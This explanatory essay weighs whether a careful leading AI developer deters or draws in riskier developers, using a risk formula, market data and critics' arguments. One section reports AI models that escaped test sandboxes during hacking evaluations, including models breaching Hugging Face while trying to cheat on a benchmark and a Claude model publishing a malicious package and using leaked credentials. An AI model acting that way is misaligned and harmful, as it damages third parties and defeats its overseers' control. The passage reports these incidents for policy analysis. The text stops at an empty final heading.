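# Does a Dominant, Reasonably Safe AI Developer Deter or Invite More Dangerous Ones?

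## What the question asks and how to count the risk

A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, and some of the people who run them say publicly that the technology could do catastrophic harm. Several went into the business anyway because they thought it better for a careful developer to lead than a careless one. People who work on AI governance disagree about whether this is right. Supporters think a careful leader takes up the customers, money and talent that reckless developers would need, and sets a standard that rivals feel pressed to match. Critics think the leader shows everyone what is possible, speeds up the field and makes a risky activity look respectable, and so brings in more of the developers it hoped to keep out. Others think who leads matters much less than whether any limit binds all developers at once.

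Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the usual example today, as OpenAI and DeepMind were before it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that a sufficiently careful company can leave the world with less AI risk than there would be "if we didn't exist". He also concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". So the strategy's best-known defender accepts that it pushes risk in both directions, and much of the disagreement is about which effect is larger.

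### Leaders, entrants and comparisons

A leader, or incumbent, is the developer with the most capable AI systems or the one with the largest share of the market. These can be different companies. The frontier is the most capable systems at a given time. A lead is the time a rival would need to match what the leader can do now.

Here, a "reasonably safe" developer is one that takes costlier precautions than its likely rivals would but still poses some risk. A dangerous entrant is a developer that reaches the frontier, or tries to, with weaker precautions than the leader's. Whether any real company fits either definition is a separate question.

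A leader can change how many developers there are, how fast they go and how careful they are, and it can improve one of these while worsening another. Amodei's "race to the top", in which rivals feel pressure to match a leader's good practices, is a claim about how careful developers are. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice won them over, and he reports that after a few such messages the other companies become much more interested in that practice. Even if he is right, the same leader could be drawing new companies into the field or shortening the time everyone has for safety work, and we could not tell from a record of copied precautions.

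It also matters who the entrant is, because different developers respond to different pressures:

- New companies need investors, chips, staff and customers before they can get near the frontier. A strong incumbent may leave them too little of these, or may convince investors that the prize is worth chasing.
- Existing rivals that cut corners are in the field already. For them the live issue is how they behave, and whether they stay.
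- Makers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download and run the system. They may not need to win customers from the leader at all, and nobody can recall a model once it is out.
- States can pay for AI out of public money and for military reasons. Amodei gives the danger of authoritarian states building powerful AI first as one of his reasons against stopping.

An argument that works for one of these may fail for another. Losing a customer to Anthropic could put a start-up out of business but barely affect a defence ministry.

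The answer also depends on whether the safe leader is compared with no leader, a reckless leader, or several equals. Amodei's "if we didn't exist" sounds like the first, but if Anthropic vanished tomorrow, some other company would lead, and the fair comparison might be with that company. People on opposite sides of this dispute often have different alternatives in mind, and the arithmetic below shows how much the choice matters.

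### Adding up the risk

Suppose that over some fixed period each developer has some chance of causing a catastrophe. Write:

- R for the total chance that at least one developer causes a catastrophe
- a for the leader's own risk
- qᵢ for the chance that developer i enters (or, if it is already there, stays)
- rᵢ for the risk that developer i brings if it does

Developer i causes a catastrophe with probability qᵢrᵢ, since it has to enter first and then go wrong. It fails to cause one with probability 1 − qᵢrᵢ. Multiplying these terms across all the developers, and by 1 − a for the leader, gives the chance that nobody causes a catastrophe. The total risk is whatever remains:

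R = 1 − (1 − a) ∏(1 − qᵢrᵢ)

where ∏ means "multiply over every i". Here is an example with invented numbers. There are five possible entrants. Each has an even chance of coming in (q = 0.5) and brings a 5% risk if it does (r = 0.05). With no leader, R = 1 − 0.975⁵, or 11.9%.

If a reasonably safe leader with a 2% risk of its own is added and its presence lowers each entrant's q to 0.2, R falls to 6.8%. If its presence instead raises q to 0.8, R rises to 20.1%. The leader's own risk is the same in both cases, so the entire difference comes from the entrants.

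| World | Leader's risk (a) | Each entrant's chance of coming in (q) | Total risk (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leader | none | 0.5 | 11.9% |
| Safe leader keeps entrants out | 0.02 | 0.2 | 6.8% |
| Safe developer has no effect on entry | 0.02 | 0.5 | 13.7% |
| Safe leader draws entrants in | 0.02 | 0.8 | 20.1% |
| Reckless leader draws entrants in | 0.05 | 0.8 | 22.5% |

A safe leader that has no effect on entry makes things worse than no leader, because it adds its own 2% risk without reducing the risk from others. To offset that 2%, it has to lower q to about 0.42. When the risks are small, R is roughly a plus the sum of the qᵢrᵢ, so lowering q by x reduces R by about 5 × 0.05 × x, which equals the leader's 0.02 when x is 0.08.

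The break-even point depends on the comparison, though. If the alternative is a world in which the same careful company is one of several equals and nobody's entry depends on it (the 13.7% row), the safe leader is an improvement whenever q is below 0.5. If the alternative is a reckless leader that raises q to 0.8, the safe leader could raise q as far as 0.92 and still be better. People can therefore approve of a safe leader that draws entrants in if they compare it with a reckless leader, and condemn it on the same facts if they compare it with no leader.

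The formula makes strong assumptions, including that the developers' risks are independent. If they all train their models in similar ways, one undiscovered flaw could affect several of them at once, and an extra developer would add less to the total risk than the formula implies. That would reduce both the harm of attracting new developers and the benefit of deterring them.

The example also holds r fixed, which leaves out the effects of speed and care. Only the product of q and r matters to the total, and in this example it has to fall below about 0.021 for the leader to reduce risk on balance. A leader that drew entrants in (q = 0.8) could therefore still do good if its example lowered their risk from 5% to about 2.6%. A leader that kept q at 0.5 but hurried everyone, raising r to 8%, would do exactly as much harm as one that raised q to 0.8 with r still at 5%. Nobody knows the real values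 of these quantities, so the formula is useful mainly for showing which of them an argument depends on.

### Who leads in December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI are close to level, and which one leads depends on the measure. Their best public models tie at about 174 on a capabilities index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. GDPx is a very hard set of 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first with 19.3%, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 16.4% and Google's best model 10.9%. They note that safety filters lower the scores of both Astra and Fable because the models refuse some work in biology and cybersecurity, so a precaution can reduce a developer's measured lead.

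A model can also lead overall but trail in a particular area. OpenAI's earlier GPT-6 Astra topped Epoch's index with 166 against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, but Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found that it was behind on software engineering by 164 to 167. Open-weight models are further back. In a September ranking by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first with 53 points, and the third-strongest open-weight model had 42.

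Sales give a somewhat different picture. According to Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter and OpenAI took in $10 billion, though ChatGPT remains dominant among consumers. Pejic also puts Anthropic's share of business spending on direct access to language models at 55%. That figure comes from Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) and deserves some caution because Menlo invests in Anthropic.

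All these capability rankings cover public models, and the companies have better ones in-house. Parekh describes an OpenAI chart on which an unreleased model already outperforms GPT-6.2 Astra at predicting text. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for roughly a year after March 2023, but in data running to mid-2026, Epoch AI found that no later model had led for much longer than three months. Those figures measure how long a single model stayed first, which is only a rough guide to how long a rival would need to catch its developer. Still, on capability, the present looks more like a world of near-equals than one with a dominant leader.

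### The dispute over "reasonably safe"

Over a few months in 2026, four companies admitted that their models had broken into other organizations' computers during tests of hacking ability. The first was OpenAI, where two models escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, while trying to cheat on a benchmark (Fortune, 2026). A monitoring tool had alerted the company to suspicious activity on June 27, but on-call staff let the evaluation continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic then searched its own records and found similar cases. Meta disclosed one in August. Google later confirmed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, according to Simon Willison's weblog (2026).

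Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agent found and used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, whereas configuration errors had left internet access open at Anthropic and Meta. In August Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) published a letter that called such misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and asked for federal testing standards. According to the account that Willison quotes, one testing contractor, Irregular, was involved in incidents at all four companies. This shared contractor is a small, concrete reason to doubt that developers' risks are independent.

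Anthropic's case is the best documented, because Anthropic published a long assessment of it. In four incidents, Claude models that had been told they were offline attacked real systems. In the worst, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. After more work, it concluded that the models had read the evidence in a biased way and pursued their task recklessly. It also admitted that its testing before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It found no attempt at concealment. In a simulated rerun, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30%.

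Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had given the model internet access on purpose, so a misconfigured test can't explain the incident.

Incident counts are a poor basis for ranking the companies. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, and a company that searches less thoroughly will find fewer incidents. The incidents do show that a, the leader's own risk, is well above zero for any company that might count as the leader, and that outsiders have little evidence for judging whose precautions are better.

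There is a similar argument over Anthropic's wider conduct. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) discusses an exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. Calvin's complaints include $500 billion of computing deals, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, a revised safety policy that dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow or stop, and the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei answered with choices that had cost the company money, including its support for a California safety law, strict filters against biological misuse, a delay in releasing a powerful model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. He granted that some of what Calvin listed were mistakes.

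Both lists can be accurate. The comparative definition requires precautions that involve sacrifice, and Amodei's list is decent evidence that Anthropic takes some. Most of Calvin's items concern speed and whether the company would ever hold itself back. Mowshowitz thinks a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". He thinks Anthropic could succeed if safety mostly takes competence and caring about the outcome, but he expects things to go badly whoever leads if it takes much more.

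## The case that a safe leader keeps dangerous developers out

Supporters of a careful leader usually make several arguments at once. Philipp Dubach summarizes them in *Two Anthropics*: a lab that cares about safety has to compete at the frontier because otherwise labs that care less will set it, and being there lets it hire the best researchers, publish practices that rivals copy, and speak credibly to lawmakers.

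This argument combines several mechanisms, each of which could work or fail on its own. A leader could deprive a dangerous developer of what it needs, press it to behave better, use the lead to prepare for it, or help write laws that bind it.

### Taking what rivals need

A strong leader raises a newcomer's costs by bidding up the price of chips and researchers, and it lowers the newcomer's expected revenue because it already has many of the customers. Some companies that would otherwise have tried to build frontier AI will therefore stay out. In the formula above, this lowers q, the chance that a developer enters or stays.

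The sums Anthropic has raised and committed are discouraging to would-be rivals. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's share prospectus, counts $141 billion raised, $131 billion of it still on hand, and roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power. The stock market listing on November 19 raised another $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to *阿莫迪* (凤凰网, 2026), an article on a Chinese news site. Other developers can't train models on the chips Anthropic has reserved, which limits their supply until manufacturers make more.

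It is less clear that second place pays badly. OpenAI now earns less than Anthropic, but in late September it was reportedly seeking to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Investors seem to value the runner-up almost as highly as the leader. They might still refuse to fund a tenth company, so this is better evidence against the claim that a leader drives out established rivals than against the claim that it discourages start-ups. None of this matters much to a developer that isn't trying to make a profit.

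Amodei doesn't rely on this argument. His list of ways Anthropic could reduce risk across the industry doesn't include depriving competitors of resources. He comes closest in wanting the United States to keep its controls on chip exports to China. But the government would be the one withholding those chips, and it could do so whoever led the market.

### Pressing rivals to match

Amodei's main argument is the race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay before Part 2, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic aimed to show that a company can build carefully and still succeed, and to "make safety something on which AI companies compete". In November he described three ways this could happen. Other companies can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them. Responsible practices attract talented people, which gives other companies a reason to match those practices.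 And when a company publishes detailed analyses of its risks, the public can oversee the industry better.

The second of these depends on what new recruits tell the companies they turned down. Amodei says that a few such messages get a rival interested in the practice "almost without fail". He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand because nobody has to coordinate it, and he thinks people underestimate it for that reason.

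This mechanism is plausible because top researchers are scarce, and a company that keeps losing them over one policy has a practical reason to change it even if its executives don't care about safety. But the evidence is Amodei's own account of how his competitors react, and he doesn't name the practices or the companies. Rivals can also become interested in a practice without adopting it, so whether they have copied Anthropic's precautions needs separate evidence. The pressure should be weakest for developers that hire from a different pool, such as a military laboratory, and for precautions that candidates can't see from outside.

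Amodei says competition for customers sometimes has a similar effect, but it can also work the other way. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, in an October post defending Anthropic's record, he said rivals sometimes use the company's strict biological safeguards as a selling point against it. A biologist whose ordinary question gets blocked has a reason to switch to a company with looser filters. So competition for customers could push the industry away from a precaution even when competition for staff pushes towards it.

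Amodei's "race to the top" requires Anthropic to be a company that researchers want to join and that competitors watch. Anthropic doesn't have to come first. Despite the name, he says, it isn't a race to finish a safe AI before someone else finishes a dangerous one. In a footnote, he adds that it still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully.

### Buying time

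A developer several months ahead of its rivals can use some of that time for testing without falling behind, whereas one that is level with them loses ground with every week of delay. A lead therefore gives a careful company time to work on safety, even if no rival leaves the field or becomes more careful.

Anthropic's best example is Mythos, its family of models with unusually strong hacking abilities. According to Amodei, as reported by Constantin, the company had these models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had better safeguards. In the meantime, it shared them only with selected organizations, which used them to protect software against hackers. Amodei thinks the delay probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". By October, Anthropic was saying that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software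 flaws. So the defenders had at most about eight months between the first Mythos-class models and a Chinese model that came close. It is less clear how much protection they gained in that time.

Safety researchers could also use the time. In his September essay, Amodei says that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models then couldn't act coherently and weren't capable of much deception or hacking. He compares studying them to learn about the dangers of advanced AI to studying human psychology with bacteria. Current models do show these problems, so researchers can learn far more from them. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment (getting AI systems to behave as their developers intend) before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

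But a year or two is much longer than the lead Amodei describes, and longer still than the three months or so for which recent models have topped Epoch AI's index. On the present numbers, a lead can be long enough to delay a release but is too short for the research period he wants. Amodei seems to recognise this, since the plan in that essay is for companies and then governments to slow down together.

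The company also has to be willing to give up some of its lead. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will carry out the rest of its pacing plan only if the whole industry does. He also reports that Anthropic's business plan depends on "closing the loop", or having AI build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. That gives it a strong reason to keep its lead. Mythos shows that Anthropic will sometimes give up months anyway, but it is only one case.

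### Gaining a say over the law

Commercial success could also help a careful developer get better laws passed. Officials want advice from people who understand the most capable systems, and a company that sells a lot of AI can support regulation without seeming to just want to hold back more successful competitors. Any good law it helps pass would also apply to developers who would never have followed its example.

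Ivan Vendrov, a former Anthropic employee, writes in *Anthropic are the Good Guys* (2026) that while he was there, the company's policy staff explicitly aimed to become the US government's most trusted adviser. He thinks they are on track to succeed. Amodei's November essay proposes legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a managed pace for frontier development.

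There are some signs that Anthropic has influenced other developers. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably to the September essay within days. Later that month, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord that called for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. But the accord is one page long, and President Trump called it "morally binding". Basu describes it as formalizing self-regulation, and Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". The accord also followed an alarming run of safety failures, so it is hard to know how much credit Anthropic deserves.

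How the company uses its influence is a bigger worry. Lansing (2026) points out in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* that Anthropic publicly opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and later endorsed the far weaker SB 53. In a reply to his critics that Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed, at a time when supporting AI regulation was politically dangerous for the company. Then in October, Anthropic's draft of a federal bill leaked. The bill would have overridden significant parts of state law, and Mowshowitz did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing.

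In PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), experts and former government evaluators made a related complaint that both leading companies' warnings seem partly designed to let them set the terms of their own safety rules. Karpf adds that Anthropic was winning the race when it proposed to slow it, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. A leader can sincerely want regulation and still prefer the kind that restricts it least, so its influence over the law is worth having only if it uses that influence for rules that would also restrain itself. The five principles, as written, would restrain the company, but the leaked draft is a reason to read the details.

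### How the arguments come apart

Taking resources from rivals and pressing them to improve have different results, though people defending a safe leader often move between the two arguments. If Anthropic takes a reckless company's customers and the company closes, there is one fewer dangerous developer. The same company would stay in business but become less dangerous if Anthropic got it to adopt better safeguards. The first outcome lowers q in the formula and the second lowers r, and either can happen without the other.

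Depriving rivals of staff and customers can conflict with getting them to adopt safer practices. Recruits can carry Amodei's message only to companies that are still hiring, and a rival that is running out of money may cut its safety staff well before it closes. Each time a rival copies one of Anthropic's practices, candidates and customers have one less reason to prefer Anthropic, which makes it a little harder to draw them away from that rival.

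Buying time requires a real lead but doesn't require other developers to do anything. Influence over the law requires government to act, and a close second might have nearly as much influence as the leader. Because these mechanisms differ, evidence for one may not support another. If OpenAI copied a safeguard from Anthropic, for example, that would support the race to the top but wouldn't show whether Anthropic keeps new companies out.

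### The 2023 version

Anthropic's original public case was narrower than any of this. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company said a major reason it existed was to do safety research on frontier systems. It thought many of the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, such as debate between AIs, or Constitutional AI, which trains a model on AI feedback guided by written principles. Researchers also need to see how safety properties change as models grow, and if large models prove very dangerous, someone has to collect convincing evidence of it. Access to another company's model through a paid interface wouldn't be enough for much of this work, so Anthropic would have to build its own.

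Anthropic saw that its safety research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, and wrote that it had to make every effort to prevent this. It generally didn't publish research on making models more capable. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to deploy Claude only after the gap between Claude and the best public systems had shrunk.

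In the statement, Anthropic hinted at a race to the top by suggesting that other developers may have a reason to invest in safety research if it also makes models more useful to customers, but it said little more about the idea. Andy Matuschak, an independent researcher who publishes his working notes, complained in *Anthropic* that the company never explained how its actions would affect other labs, or why they would pay attention to its safety work. He also asked why its founders, funders and staff wouldn't give in to their enormous incentives to accelerate. Amodei's recruiting story is a reasonable answer to the question about other labs. The question about incentives has become harder to answer now that the company has public shareholders.

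### The replacement argument

By January 2026, Anthropic was giving a different justification. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how its models should behave, describes the company's strategy as "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic says, safety-focused labs should be at the frontier so that they don't "cede that ground to developers less focused on safety".

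The "if" is important, because the argument assumes that three things would survive the careful developer's departure:

- **Demand.** Customers would buy similar systems from someone else. This seems likely for Anthropic today, since OpenAI and Google sell close substitutes. It is less certain for uses that customers took up only because Claude was good at them.
- **Talent.** Either the same researchers would go to less careful companies or other people could do their work. Amodei's recruiting story supports this, because the candidates he describes had offers elsewhere. But the 2023 statement also says that several of Anthropic's founders had worked out scaling laws (which predict how much better a model gets as it grows) and led the training of GPT-3. Few people could have done that in 2019 and 2020. If such people had left the field altogether, others might have taken noticeably longer.
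- **Capital.** Investors would have put the money into another developer. OpenAI's fundraising suggests that many would. Some of Anthropic's backers may have wanted a safety-minded company specifically, though, and some may have invested in AI only because Anthropic made the returns look so large.

A careful leader can make the world safer by staying even if it isn't certain that a less careful developer would replace it. Take the invented numbers from before, where the careful leader brings a 2% risk and a less careful developer brings 5%. Suppose that if the leader left, a less careful developer would take its place with probability s, and everyone else would carry on as before. Leaving increases the risk if s × 0.05 is greater than 0.02, so s must be above 0.4. With several companies already level or nearly so, s looks likely to be above 0.4 in 2026. That was less likely when Anthropic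 started, because there were fewer companies to take over.

Amodei also raises a worry about authoritarian states in his September essay, which is the same argument applied to countries. It is a decent reason for some company in a democracy to be at the frontier, but a much weaker reason for that company to be Anthropic, since OpenAI and Google would still be there if Anthropic stopped.

### Staying near the frontier or moving it

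Even if all three assumptions hold, the replacement argument mainly justifies staying near the frontier. Suppose a careful company releases a model that another company would have matched three months later. The argument can excuse building the model, because someone else would have built it anyway, but it can't excuse releasing it three months early, which leaves everyone less time to prepare and gives rivals a new target to chase. To justify advancing the frontier, a company would have to show that its replacement would have moved just as fast, or that being ahead brings some other benefit.

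Anthropic's 2022 decision to hold back Claude fits the more modest policy of staying near the frontier better than its recent conduct does. The company said it had a several-month lead with Mythos, and in November a group estimated that Anthropic was developing AI systems twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026).

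Amodei's defence is that being ahead brings another benefit, because the leading company "can pull others upward with more force". Even his own statements don't make clear how much more. In the October reply that Mowshowitz reprints, he says the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" when the company is at the frontier. Constantin reports this as a claim that the strategy works only at the frontier, which is stronger than what Amodei wrote and conflicts with his footnote about companies that aren't leading. A company can also be "at the frontier" while level with two or three others. If a company in that position already has most of the influence a leader would have, it may gain little more by moving ahead.

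However, Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field. He calls this "a real tension" and admits that Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling it, but says the company's record still validates the strategy. As evidence, he cites the fact that Anthropic gave up revenue and parts of its lead. But we can't tell from those sacrifices how much faster OpenAI, Google or the Chinese labs moved because Claude was ahead of them.

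It wouldn't take much acceleration to cancel the benefit. In the earlier example, each of five possible entrants has an even chance of entering and poses a 5% risk if it does. If a less careful developer that wouldn't push the field as hard is certain to replace the leader, the leader cuts total risk from 16.3% to 13.7% by staying. But that advantage disappears if the leader's speed leaves the entrants less time for safety work and so raises the risk from each of them from 5% to about 6.2%.

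## The case that a safe leader draws dangerous developers in

Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field. Critics think a successful leader also gives outsiders reasons to enter, and some of the means. It shows that the technology works and is profitable, leaks know-how, makes the work respectable, and frightens others into building their own systems. It also presses rivals to hurry, which mostly raises r in the formula, the risk each developer brings. The other effects mostly raise q, the chance that a developer enters or stays.

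### Showing that it works

Once one company has shown that an expensive line of research pays off, later investors take less risk. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google's parent company reportedly declared a "code red" and put far more effort into AI products, according to *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023). Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, writes in *What just happened?* that the launch brought many billions of dollars into the field.

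If demonstration matters, money and new developers should arrive after a visible success rather than after the technical work behind it. ChatGPT fits this fairly well. Much of its technology existed before its release, but the rush of money and new developers came afterward. OpenAI had been working since at least 2021 on WebGPT, a system that answered questions by browsing the internet, and someone on the team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

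Warnings can advertise the technology too. Guest and colleagues point out that people who argue AI is very dangerous usually also claim that it will be very powerful. Some listeners may then build it for fear of being left behind. When Anthropic announced in April that it had a model too good at hacking to release, it also let defence ministries know that such a model could be built.

### Passing know-how to followers

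Followers can read the leader's papers, hire its staff and train on its models' outputs (distillation). Thompson (2026) says in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that Anthropic and OpenAI have together lost tens of billions of dollars building models that open-weight developers, mostly Chinese, then distil and turn into commodities. Staff who change employers carry knowledge both to and from the leader. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model.

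Safety research can leak in the same way. Researchers worried about alignment did much of the early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Ngo cites an OpenAI result in which raters preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model more than 100 times its size. OpenAI then used the method to train ChatGPT. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers involved, thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on good sample conversations instead. Ngo finds that hard to believe, given the size of the gap.

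On this account, followers should stay about the same distance behind however much the leader spends, and should spend less to reach each level of ability. They may also be less careful, because a company can use a model's outputs to copy much of what it can do without copying the monitoring and testing around it. The leader can slow this copying by keeping its best models private, but then it can't sell them.

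### Making the work respectable

Someone who would never work for an AI company that dismisses catastrophic risk might work for one that takes it seriously. Carlsmith (2025) describes such a move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He had led a team studying AI risk at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and left to help design Claude's character. Although that job isn't about making models more capable, others may find it easier to join a frontier company after a well-known writer on AI risk has done so.

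A safe leader's respectability can draw in dangerous developers only if it extends to other companies. The leader's recruits might later move to a less careful company, and investors who profited from Anthropic might look for another AI developer to fund. Officials who have met a responsible developer might decide that the industry doesn't need binding limits.

Guest and colleagues describe a related problem, a false sense of security. The techniques that make today's models behave well may fail on stronger ones, yet the public may conclude from that good behavior that AI in general is under control. Guest and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which behaved badly in public in early 2023. They suggest it may have been good for the world that Microsoft didn't use the available techniques to prevent this, because the episode made people aware of alignment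 problems without causing much harm. A careful leader with well-behaved products gives the public fewer such warnings.

If a safe leader makes AI development seem legitimate, calls for restraint should be weakest while people trust that leader. But Anthropic's reputation has recently attracted criticism too. Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) announced a statement whose signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker and cofounders of xAI and Hugging Face. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, called Anthropic "the most guilty of all the AI companies" over its pursuit of AI that can build itself. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that the company is losing allies who helped make it. Critics can accuse a company of hypocrisy only if it has made promises, so a safe reputation may protect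 a company less from criticism as it grows, though that wouldn't undo any effect the reputation had earlier.

### Fear of being dominated

Some developers enter because they don't want to depend on whoever is ahead. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argues this in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), a reply to the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander's *Against SURA* (2026) defends "Plan C", a fallback in case nobody can get a global pause. The companies that take alignment seriously would get as far ahead as they can, then pause together for as long as their joint lead lasts. During the pause they would use their almost-superintelligent models for alignment research, and they would release a hopefully aligned superintelligence just before less careful companies catch up.

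Buterin thinks this plan works the same way as the openly nationalistic one he sees elsewhere in the industry. In both, the good guys accelerate to have time to do good things before the bad guys become dangerous. People outside the leading companies have no particular reason to agree about who the good guys are. Many of them expect AI to be like a new industrial revolution, and would naturally want it shared instead of controlled by a small group in one country. Buterin has some sympathy for open-weight developers in China and elsewhere for this reason, though he claims only medium confidence in any of his views.

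States and open-weight developers with this motive would probably respond to signs of control, such as restricted access or talk of winning, and would be hard to deter with a better or cheaper product. They might fear something like what happened in June, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Thompson reports that Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all customers to comply. Any foreign business relying on them had reason to want an alternative. But because the order came from the US government, a foreign buyer would have much the same worry about any American leader.

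### Pressing rivals to hurry

A company that is behind can catch up by testing less. It gets the benefit quickly, while the rest of the world bears most of the added risk. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, blames the rift between Anthropic and OpenAI for something like a race to build ever stronger models. If so, the founding of Anthropic as a more careful company gave OpenAI another competitor it felt it had to beat.

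We should then see rivals release earlier or shorten their testing when the leader moves, especially rivals close enough to catch up. Those rivals put the same pressure on the leader. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), the pseudonymous writer CA23 thinks Anthropic is in effect following something like Plan C, and expects its lead to be less than a month when the time comes to pause. On that estimate, Anthropic would have raced for years and gained only a few weeks for safety research.

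### Why a careful company keeps racing

In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Shaya Zarkesh (2026) tries to explain why people who fear a race would keep taking part in it. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers, and later led a research infrastructure team. Zarkesh quit in the summer of 2026, partly because of doubts about whether the world was better off with Anthropic in it.

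The letter starts from the premise, which Zarkesh considers sincere, that the world is better off if the people building advanced AI understand its risks and will make sacrifices to avoid them. But if you believe your company is more likely than its competitors to do good, you have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead. You start to see speeding up as a duty and a precaution that might put the company behind as harmful. Zarkesh was disturbed by how strong the case had to be before Anthropic would risk falling behind.

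Zarkesh thinks this helps explain how Anthropic's strategy changed. The company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. It then decided to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to favor pushing towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Some safety policies also gave way to competitive pressure.

The same belief gives a developer an incentive to think badly of its competitors. Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely by saying that it can't trust others to lead, so the better it thinks of OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, the weaker that justification becomes. Individuals have a similar incentive, because people who see themselves as altruists find it very uncomfortable to think that their work does harm. Zarkesh didn't recognise the full extent of this motivated reasoning until after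 leaving.

In the letter, Zarkesh accuses Anthropic of speeding up the race by advancing the frontier, helping China through distillation, and pushing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement. Zarkesh considers the company's hawkish attitude to rivals and to China more harmful, because it has made cooperation harder. The assumption that nobody else will cooperate could be self-fulfilling, because a company that acts on it helps create the conditions in which its strategy makes sense.

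Zarkesh also gives Anthropic a great deal of credit for setting an example on safety and openness, producing useful alignment research, helping politicians with regulation and doing much to make people aware of the dangers. The company has recently brought in outside evaluators, delayed its next frontier pretraining run and moved a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety. Zarkesh doesn't ask Anthropic to close, and argues that the case for it no longer has to rest on pessimism about its competitors and that it is now in an extraordinary position to do good.

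Zarkesh points to OpenAI's decision to publish its models' perplexity losses, a measure of how well they predict text, as a promising step towards an agreed way of pacing development. Zarkesh admits that OpenAI may favour this measure because it suits the company, and that the measure is only a very rough guide to how much harm a model could do. Zarkesh worries that someone can find a reasonable objection to almost any mechanism, and that Anthropic may not be able to separate its objections from its interests. On December 4, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure is easy to game. Zarkesh expected this kind of objection, but it could still be correct.

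The letter is good evidence of how Anthropic's decisions looked to someone inside. It is weaker evidence of acceleration, because Zarkesh doesn't estimate how fast OpenAI or Google would have moved otherwise. An incentive to distrust competitors also doesn't make the distrust mistaken. Coxon, who worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, says people at Anthropic "believe no one else will act responsibly", which supports Zarkesh's account of the belief. But Coxon also says that many people at OpenAI haven't deeply absorbed what is at stake, so the belief may be partly true.

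### Safety as a licence, and the duty it brings

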